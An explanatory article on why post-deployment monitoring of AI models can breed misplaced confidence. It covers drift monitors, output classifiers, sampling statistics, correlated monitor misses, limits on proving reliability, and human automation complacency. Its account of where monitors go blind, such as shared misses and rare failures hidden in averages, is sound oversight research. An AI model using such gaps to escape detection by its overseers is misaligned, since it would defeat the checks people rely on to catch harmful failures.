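# How monitoring of deployed AI models can create misplaced confidence

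## What is watched after an AI model is released

Post-deployment monitoring means checking an AI model for failures while people are using it. A *deployed model* is one in real use rather than one its developers are still testing. It may answer questions from the public, score loan applications or mark suspicious areas on X-rays. A *monitor* is any person, statistic or program that checks a deployed model for failures. Many monitoring tools come from engineers who monitored software long before modern AI, and AI models can fail in ways these tools do not detect.

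Monitoring finds failures, but it also gives the people who run a model a reason to believe that the model is safe. This belief becomes *misplaced confidence* when it grows stronger than the monitoring can support. Whether that happens in an organisation depends on what its monitors measure and what people do with the results.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers normally test a model before release, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed ways of scoring the answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these tests valuable but inherently limited. Most take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also give different answers to the same request, so one good answer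 in a test does not guarantee that the next will be good.

In medicine, for example, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes an evaluation of language models, the systems behind chatbots. The evaluation assumed that a user writes one message containing all the relevant facts and then follows the advice perfectly. Real patients leave things out, and some ignore the advice. The paper attributes much of the gap between test results and real performance to such unstated assumptions, and argues that better models and benchmarks alone will not close it.

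The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, calls this the "evaluation gap" and gives an example. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to prefer one version to the other.

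Even a perfect test would go out of date, because the model's users, its input data, and the software around it change.

A hypothetical AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and 10 of them contain a dangerous failure. For example, it might give a parent a badly wrong dose for a child's medicine in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else. The company that runs the assistant does not know about these 10 failures and can learn about them only through its monitors.

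### The monitors and what each measures

The oldest measures are service statistics: uptime (the share of time the system is available), response speed, number of requests and number of software errors. They matter because a hospital cannot use a model that is offline. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy or safety declines, which it calls a silent failure. Service statistics would not reveal any of the assistant's 10 bad doses, because the assistant would return each one promptly and without an error code.

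Accuracy against *ground truth*, the correct answer or real outcome, is much closer to what people want to know. A bank can compare a fraud model's predictions with the payments that later proved fraudulent. But Naveed and colleagues note that outcomes may arrive late or never, and that corrective action can prevent them from being observed. If nurses treat every patient whom a model marks as likely to deteriorate, nobody learns which of those patients would have deteriorated without treatment. A conversation about a child's fever usually has no recorded right answer, so someone has to write one. This costs money, so organisations that do it at all do it for a sample.

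Drift monitors are an attempt to work around the shortage of ground truth. *Drift* is a change, after release, in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the right answer. A *drift monitor* is a statistical test that compares recent data with reference data and raises an alert when they differ. An engineer chooses the reference data, such as the training data or data from a month when the model worked well. The program then collects a recent batch and computes either how far apart the two distributions are or how surprising the difference would be if nothing had changed. It can compare the model's inputs, such as patients' ages, or its outputs, such as the number of loans it approves, and neither comparison needs ground truth.

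Drift monitoring can detect a shift in a model's outputs, but a shift does not by itself establish that the outputs have got worse, since the world may have changed and the model may have followed it correctly. For this reason, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that detecting a change in the data and detecting a loss of performance are separate statistical problems, each needing its own test. In another kind of drift, the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. This is arguably the most worrying kind, and only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor it. Drift monitoring also does not help with a fault that was there from the start. If the assistant has produced 10 bad doses a day since its first day, the reference data contain them too, so there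 is no change to detect.

An *output classifier* is a program, often itself an AI model, that scores another model's outputs or conversations for a given kind of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes specialised safety models that score conversations against a list of hazards. Depending on the score, the system may block the answer, store the conversation or pass it to a person. This is the first of the automated monitors here that examines the content of the conversation, which makes it the most promising for the assistant's problem. However, it covers only the hazards on its list, so a classifier for violence and self-harm has no category for a politely worded answer that recommends too high a dose.

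Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dealt with this limitation when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It used classifiers to detect harms it had anticipated, such as the creation of social media accounts. It also automatically summarized activity, then summarized those summaries, so that human reviewers could notice harms nobody had listed. The company's general account of its work, *Building safeguards for Claude*, also treats enforcing known rules and searching for new kinds of misuse as separate tasks.

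User ratings and complaints are easy to collect and come from the people who saw the answer, but they are a skewed sample. One participant in NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, so that only unhappy users would reply. Users who do not know that they can report a problem will not report it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges complaints and similar after-the-fact signals unlikely to be sufficient on their own for generative AI in health. Users can also only complain about failures they notice, and a parent who trusts an answer that gives the wrong dose may well press the thumbs-up button.

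Human reviewers either approve each output before it takes effect, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop", or read a selection of outputs afterwards. Approval suits slow decisions with high stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that it is often impractical where decisions come too fast, as in a chat application with millions of users, and that people in the loop tend to trust the system more than they should. Reading a selection takes less work, but a reviewer who reads a few hundred of the assistant's conversations on a given day will usually see none of the 10 unless something has already pointed to them.

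Finally, a dashboard gathers these measurements into charts and coloured indicators, which is convenient but adds no evidence. Any gaps in the measurements remain, and a row of green lights may make them harder to notice. Unlike an alert, which is sent to someone, a dashboard works only if someone looks at it. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the work of choosing what to measure and finding out what an alert means.

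Usually, no single organisation holds all the measurements. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* describes an arrangement in which the developer tracks drift and system stability, while the hospital or other adopter monitors safety in daily use. Barriers to sharing data can prevent them from combining their measurements.

Rao and colleagues used three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring by purpose into six categories, each with a guiding question.

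| Category | Guiding question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Functions, capabilities and features |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Infrastructure |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Interactions between people and the system |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Points of vulnerability |
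| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Fit with laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Properties with wide downstream effects |

The categories overlap, as their source notes. Service statistics belong under operational monitoring, accuracy and drift mainly under functionality, and user ratings mainly under human factors. An output classifier can serve several purposes. The table helps identify purposes an organisation has neglected entirely, but it doesn't show how well a measurement answers the question beside it. An organisation could monitor something in all six rows and still miss the 10 conversations.

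### How good is the monitor?

A monitor can be wrong, so its performance needs to be measured too. Suppose the company gives its assistant an output classifier that assigns each conversation a danger score. The *alert threshold* is the score at which the classifier raises an alert.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the monitor catches; the rest are its misses. For the assistant, it is the share of the 10 dangerous conversations that set off an alert. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which for the assistant means the share of the other 99,990 conversations. *Precision* is the share of the monitor's alerts that are set off by real failures. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures, which for the assistant is 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000.

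People easily confuse the false alarm rate with precision, because both concern mistaken alerts. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags, while precision is the share of its alerts that are real failures. The difference matters a great deal when failures are rare, because precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. The same classifier will have lower precision on a service where failures are rarer. Lowering the threshold for an alert generally catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional failure caught.

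Sensitivity is also much harder for an organisation to measure than precision. Staff learn the precision as they check alerts, but measuring sensitivity requires knowing about failures that set off no alert, and those are the ones nobody has found. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. The tools without a formal evaluation don't necessarily work badly, but a buyer often has little basis for judging how well a tool works.

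### Four ways to misplaced confidence

Safety researchers described this general problem before it arose with AI. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance ("probative" means tending to prove something). The paper finds it both in accidents examined with hindsight and in daily safety work. This suggests a test for any monitor, which is whether its readings would have been different if the model had been unsafe. If not, a reassuring reading is no evidence of safety, however diligently it was collected. Confidence in a deployed AI model can exceed the evidence in four ways.

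The failure may not show up in anything the organisation measures. The assistant's bad doses do not affect uptime or speed, and they may not resemble any harm on the classifier's list. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get, and logs of response times are very easy to get. A company that has excellent logs of response times but does not measure whether the medical advice is right can therefore feel better informed than it is.

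Even when a failure leaves a trace, an average can hide it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting decline in medical AI, warns that a system may show stable accuracy overall while underperforming for certain ethnic groups. Averages also hide rare failures. Even if the company could grade every conversation correctly, 10 failures among 100,000 would not change an accuracy percentage rounded to one decimal place. An average also counts a spelling mistake and an overdose equally, unless someone has chosen to weight them differently.

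Sometimes a monitor works and issues a warning, but nobody acts on it effectively. Badly set thresholds can produce so many alerts that engineers stop taking them seriously, and when responsibilities are unclear, each team may assume that another is handling the problem. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Confidence is misplaced in these cases because people count the alert as protection, when only the response to it protects anyone. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework in use at Stanford Health Care that is instead based on a duty to take specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended.

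Monitoring can also create misplaced confidence because people may check less when a monitor is in place. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate calls for, usually after it has performed well for a while. People can become complacent about the monitor as easily as about the model, and *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, an opinion article in the trade publication RTInsights, argues that greater accuracy can make this worse. Reduced checking can also make the service less safe. If people keep checking as before, a monitor that misses the assistant's bad doses leaves the children as safe as they were without it. But a pharmacist who used to read some of the answers about medicines, and occasionally caught a bad dose, might stop when the classifier is introduced. If the classifier misses the doses that the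 pharmacist would have caught, the service is more dangerous than it was before monitoring began, even though the company is more confident in it.

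## How much a clean record can prove about rare failures

Suppose the company behind the assistant picks 3,000 of a day's 100,000 conversations at random, pays experts to read them, and finds no dangerous failure. This reassuring result is also the usual one when 10 of the day's conversations contain such a failure, because a random sample of 3,000 will miss all 10 about 74% of the time. How much such a sample proves can be calculated, provided that the sample is representative, the failure rate is stable and the reviewers recognise failures.

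### No failures in a sample

Let *p* be the share of conversations that contain a dangerous failure. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean sample requires a great deal of luck. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at luck of one in 20, so they solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

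Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, after *n* cases without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. "Confidence" here means only that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would contain no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications, or who have not yet had a serious complication themselves.

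For the assistant, 3,000 clean reviews are consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100 dangerous conversations a day, which is 10 times the true number. If the reviewers recognise only 70% of the failures they read, that bound covers only the failures they would recognise, and the bound on all failures rises to 100/0.7, or about 143 a day.

| Clean reviews | Failures a day not ruled out | The same, if reviewers catch 70% | Chance of a clean sample at 10 failures a day |
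|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 1,430 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 143 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 14 | 5% |

The chances in the last column assume that reviewers catch every failure they read and that the sample is a small part of the traffic. Reading 30,000 randomly chosen conversations would very probably expose the problem, but it would take 100 days at 300 conversations a day, and 2,500 hours of an expert's time at five minutes each.

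It is also easy to read the bound too pessimistically, by treating a limit of 100 failures a day as an estimate that there are 100. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism grows when people combine several bounds. If reviewers look for ten kinds of failure in the same 3,000 conversations and find none, adding up the ten bounds gives 1,000 failures a day, although the sample supports a limit of 100 for all ten kinds together. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using whatever else is known about the risk.

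Whether the sample is representative matters more than this arithmetic. If reviewers read only English conversations, 3/*n* limits the failure rate only for English conversations. Reviewers can find more failures by choosing suspicious conversations, but 3/*n* then no longer applies to the traffic as a whole.

### Failures hidden in an average

Many organisations track accuracy instead of counting severe failures. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, and an update lowers this to 60% for users who write in a particular language. If those users ask 1% of all questions, overall accuracy falls by 0.35 percentage points (0.01 × 35), to 94.65%. If they ask 1,000 questions a day, they now get about 400 wrong answers a day instead of 50.

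A fall of 0.35 points would be hard to see on a chart even if accuracy on all other answers stayed the same, because random variation between samples of 3,000 graded answers typically shifts measured accuracy by about 0.4 points. But anyone who looked separately at the 30 or so answers from the affected group would notice at once that the number correct had dropped from 28 or 29 to about 18.

It is hard to know which group to look at. Dolin and colleagues propose searching all groups above some minimum size for the one whose performance has fallen most. They also propose testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers across kinds of patient has changed, which can reveal a decline in some groups while the overall score stays level. Both methods need graded answers, and a search through many groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance. Neither method helps much with the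 10 bad doses if those are scattered across all kinds of user.

### Precision when failures are rare

An output classifier can examine every conversation, which removes the problem of sampling. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it flags 9.5 of the 10 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 of the other 99,990. The staff receive about 1,009 alerts, and about one in 106 is a real failure.

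The classifier is still very useful, because its thousand daily alerts contain nine or ten dangerous failures, whereas a thousand conversations chosen at random each day would contain about one every 10 days. But the company benefits only if people read the alerts carefully, and experiments on human supervisors suggest they may not. For half the alerts to be real at the same sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500.

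Several common ways of describing a classifier hide all this. The classifier in the example is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time. The company could also truthfully announce that 99.9995% of unflagged conversations are free of dangerous failures, but the figure would be that high almost entirely because failures are rare. Technical papers often report the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which combines a classifier's sensitivity and false alarm rate across all possible thresholds. Neither of these depends on the base rate, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC and a precision of 1%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that AUC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and that researchers therefore supplement it with curves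 that plot precision against sensitivity.

### How long a change takes to notice

Now suppose the company knows its normal rate is 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 conversations, and an update raises it to 2. How many conversations must reviewers read to notice the increase?

The answer depends on which errors the company will tolerate. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it has happened. The second figure is the test's *power*. With *p*₀ for the old rate and *p*₁ for the new, the usual normal approximation gives

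*n* = (1.645√*p*₀ + 0.842√*p*₁)² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The result is about 80,000 reviewed conversations. A sample of that size contains 8 failures on average at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the company would raise the alarm at 13.

Reviewing 80,000 conversations takes 27 days at 3,000 a day, and the update causes about 270 additional dangerous conversations in that time. At 300 a day, the review takes almost nine months. If reviewers catch only 70% of failures, the company needs about 115,000 conversations. These figures hold only if the company knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs roughly 185,000 conversations from before the update and another 185,000 from after it.

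### Testing every day

Few companies would wait 27 days and then test once. Dashboards make it easy to look every morning, and a program may run the test every hour. The 5% false alarm rate applies to each test, so testing more often produces more false alarms. A daily test on fresh data produces about 18 a year when nothing is wrong. An organisation that tests 20 independent measures this way can expect one false alarm a day.

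Daily testing is faster. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations each day and raise the alarm whenever they find two or more failures. At the old rate, this happens by chance on 3.7% of days, or about once in 27 days. After the doubling, it happens on 12% of days, so the first alarm comes after eight days on average. But the staff were already getting such an alarm about once a month, and this one looks no different. Testing the accumulated total each day makes false alarms build up more slowly, because each day's total includes the earlier data, but if the testing continues indefinitely, random variation will eventually cross any fixed significance threshold.

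A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checks. Each day an engineer adds the number of failures found to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the total go below zero. For the assistant, with 0.3 failures a day expected at the old rate and 0.6 at the new one, a suitable allowance is 0.43. At the old rate, the total keeps falling back to zero. After the rate doubles, the total rises by about 0.17 a day on average, so many days of weak evidence add up to an alarm. False alarms will still occur, but the engineer sets the alarm level according to how often, on average, the organisation is willing to have them.

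An *anytime-valid test* gives a stronger guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. Each failure the reviewers find doubles the gambler's money, and each harmless conversation reduces it by about 0.01%. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So the company can check the balance whenever it likes and raise the alarm at 20 dollars.

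The guarantee slows detection if the change happens late. After 100,000 reviews at the old rate, with the expected 10 failures, the gambler has about five cents left and must win back the losses before raising an alarm. The CUSUM avoids this because it has a floor at zero, which keeps a long good spell from offsetting a later decline. The logarithm of the gambler's money, with a floor at zero, is the same CUSUM on a different scale.

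Dolin and colleagues recommend anytime-valid methods for organisations that run many monitors at once. Their broader argument is about medical AI that makes diagnoses or predicts risk. They report that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. They want monitoring to use "statistically valid" tests, which have stated assumptions and explicit guarantees about error rates. A hospital would test whether its data had changed, then whether performance had fallen by more than a preset margin, and then which patients were affected. They prefer this to three alternatives. Models that keep updating themselves need frequent ground truth and are hard to audit. Bayesian methods for detecting when a change occurred depend on well-founded starting assumptions, which clinics rarely have. Methods based on conformal prediction,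 which attaches a range of plausible answers to each output, assume that the order of cases does not matter, but in hospitals it often does.

This would be a clear improvement on occasional manual checks, but a statistically valid test can still produce misplaced confidence. The proposed performance test starts from the hypothesis that the model is fine, and the hospital accepts this unless there is strong evidence against it, which a small number of graded cases will seldom provide. On the assistant's daily sample of 3,000, the test described above has a valid false alarm rate of 3.7%, but it misses a doubling of dangerous failures 88% of the time. A test that raises no alarm therefore gives little assurance until someone has worked out its power. Dolin and colleagues do call for controlling missed changes as well as false alarms, and they describe a trade-off between false alarms, delay,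 the cost of ground truth and how finely the hospital divides its patients. Their framework does not yet cover language models.

### Two monitors that miss the same failures

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. The share that gets past both is 1% (0.1 × 0.1) only if the second monitor is no more likely than usual to miss a failure that the first has missed. If both always miss the same failures, 10% still get through, and adding the second monitor reassures people without catching any more failures.

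The joint miss rate usually falls between these extremes, because some failures are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's dangerous answers are easy to spot, and each monitor misses 5% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and each monitor misses 55% of those. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 3.25% of failures, more than three times the 1% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

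Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make computers safer by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a vote. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that even versions that are independent in a precise sense will tend to fail together, because a failure by one version suggests that the input was difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million test inputs, and simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. In later experiments, using several versions did improve reliability, but by much less than one would expect from multiplying their failure probabilities together.

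An organisation also cannot easily check that its monitors are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* of program versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, several hundred times too low. The assistant's company is in a worse position, because a failure that gets past both monitors leaves no record unless someone discovers it another way.

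### The limits on proving very high reliability

The rule of three shows why very low failure rates are hard to prove. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion cases, an organisation needs about three billion cases without a failure.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. They also considered extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. For one real program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

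Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Extreme reliability may be measurable if a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than real time. Testing a system that takes one input a day and needs a tenth of a second per test would require a little over a year. An AI model can answer millions of stored questions in a short time, but Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For the assistant, checking the answers accounts for nearly all the effort.

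Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that after a program has run for a time *t* without failing, an observer with no previous knowledge should expect an even chance of a failure within another period of length *t*. A thousand hours without failure thus give the observer even odds of another thousand, but very little evidence about the next million. One reason is that many individual faults cause errors extremely rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

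The best-known application is to self-driving cars. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than human drivers', which is the rule of three again. Showing with 80% power that the fleet was 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, and showing that it was 5% safer would take 215 billion. The report presumes that the car is no safer than a human driver until the miles show otherwise, so a shortage of data counts against the car, whereas in the hospital test described earlier it counts in the model's favour.

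These limits depend on how rare the failure is and how much experience is available. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Ten thousand cars would need less than seven weeks. For injuries, which are far more common than deaths, 3.9 million clean miles are enough. But *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on safety-relevant machine learning, still treats mileage alone as an impractical way to demonstrate safety from rare catastrophes. The difficulty with cars is accumulating enough miles, since someone normally notices a fatal crash. The assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, but too few people can tell which of them were dangerous.

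### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

Engineers assessing a car or a medical assistant already know something about how it was built and how it performed in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with a clean record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* to reply to the RAND calculation.

Suppose that before any road testing, the engineers have good reason to be 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues assume the least favourable beliefs compatible with that one statement, which are a 90% chance that the car only just meets the target and a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in the car's favour are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the clean record has to be about 2.1 times as likely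 for a car that meets the target as for one at the human rate. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the record has to be 171 times as likely, which takes 476 million miles.

In the same calculation for the assistant, suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and starts out 90% confident that it is at most 1 in a million. It then needs about 7,500 clean reviews instead of 30,000. But the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and at that rate there is a 47% chance that all 7,500 reviews will be clean. If the company had no good basis for its initial 90% confidence, it could easily conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 when it isn't, even though it did the calculation correctly.

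The argument therefore depends on where the initial confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest sources such as a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A good record with earlier products is much weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that is 86%. They accept that combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, but not dramatically more.

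Once failures occur, the conservative method also requires much more evidence than the classical one. In a scenario with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed about 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the classical calculation needed 5 billion. The level of detail in the failure records matters too. Salako and Muhammad studied a classifier that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, and compared records that distinguish missed dangers from false alarms with records that only count errors. With no errors, both gave the same result. After a single error, using only the error count could make it seem that confidence could be restored with about a thousandth of the further error-free operation that the detailed analysis required. Under weaker starting assumptions, no amount of error-free operation would restore 95% confidence in the detailed analysis.

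### When the failure rate does not stay the same

All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its environment changes. Companies often update AI models, and after each update it is unclear how much of the old record still applies. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a car's 69 million clean miles count after a software update. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, all the old miles count. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, they need 170 million, more than the original version required, because the strong initial evidence was about the old version. Moving to a new setting can also make old evidence count for less. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational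 Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean test scenarios from the old setting were worth about 120 from the new one.

Cases may also depend on one another. A company learns less from a thousand conversations about the same news story than from a thousand about different subjects. Salako and Muhammad examined this by letting the outcome of each case depend on the one before, while an assessor was slightly unsure whether such dependence existed. As the clean record grew, the confidence they could guarantee rose at first and then fell, eventually towards zero. A very long run without failures can be a sign that conditions have stayed easy, in which case the record is weak evidence of how the system will behave when they change.

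## Experiments on people who supervise reliable automation

In experiments, the share of failures that people catch depends heavily on how rare the failures are and on what else people have to do. Reviewers therefore don't recognise a fixed share of the failures they read, such as the 70% a calculation might assume. Psychologists have studied this since at least the early 1990s in simulated cockpits, where an automated system does part of the work and a pilot must notice when it fails.

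### Failures behind a green light

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation. In the main task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

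*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a more detailed account of an experiment with the same design and 24 adult participants. Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) at its better setting and nine (56.25%) at its worse setting. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, and also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

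After the fourth block, participants with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while those with a constant system still caught few. The constant group steered and managed fuel no better than the others, so neglecting the gauges had not helped them with their other tasks. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

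Participants whose system always caught 56% of malfunctions did no better than those whose system always caught 87.5%, although the worse system gave them seven misses to notice in every block instead of two. This does not fit the usual summary that people relax when automation is good. Performance seemed to depend instead on whether the automation behaved the same way from one block to the next. However, the groups were small enough that a real difference could have gone undetected, and both systems were far less reliable than anything a company would call reliable today. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem at 99% reliability or above, but the experiment did not test levels that high.

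The 1993 paper also tested people whose only task was watching the gauges. They detected the failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable, a result that became important for later theory.

### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise automation and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

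They describe a person who has several jobs and cannot watch all of them. The automated job seems to be going well, while neglecting a manual job has an immediate, visible effect, such as an aircraft drifting off course, so the person attends to the manual jobs. The first few skipped checks cause no harm because the automation was right on those occasions, and the person learns to treat skipping as safe. When the automation does fail, the evidence is on the screen but nobody is looking at it. This can happen without laziness or a conscious decision to trust the machine.

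How complacent people become depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Gawron's (2019) review *Nothing Can Go Wrong* describes an experiment in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency. Those who scored high later did worse at monitoring an automated system and tended to be more prone to boredom. The review also cites an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most frequent reason for that failure was distraction by another task, which fits the attention account.

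Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent *automation bias*, which means following an automated system's advice, or taking its lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence to the contrary.

Seeing an aid fail seems to be better than a warning at getting people to check it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that in earlier studies people were more likely to accept a diagnosis unchecked if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training. In their own second experiment, failures affected people more strongly than a run of reliable performance did. Training can therefore help by letting people see failures. An organisation whose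 monitor has never visibly failed is in the worst position, because reliable performance reduces checking and its staff have seen no failures to restore it.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice from the automation.

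Commission errors can make people perform worse than they would with no help. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. When an aid correctly identified the problem, pilots made many more correct decisions than they did alone. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than alone, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This drop in performance was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

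In other experiments, people monitored the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. An automated aid announced each fault, diagnosed it and suggested repairs. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings needed to check it.

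A minority had checked, however, and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three routes to this error. People may fail to check. They may check, see the contradiction, and decide to believe the aid. Or they may open the relevant reading without taking in what it shows, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing. This matters for human review of AI outputs, because confirming from a log that a reviewer opened every flagged conversation rules out only the first route.

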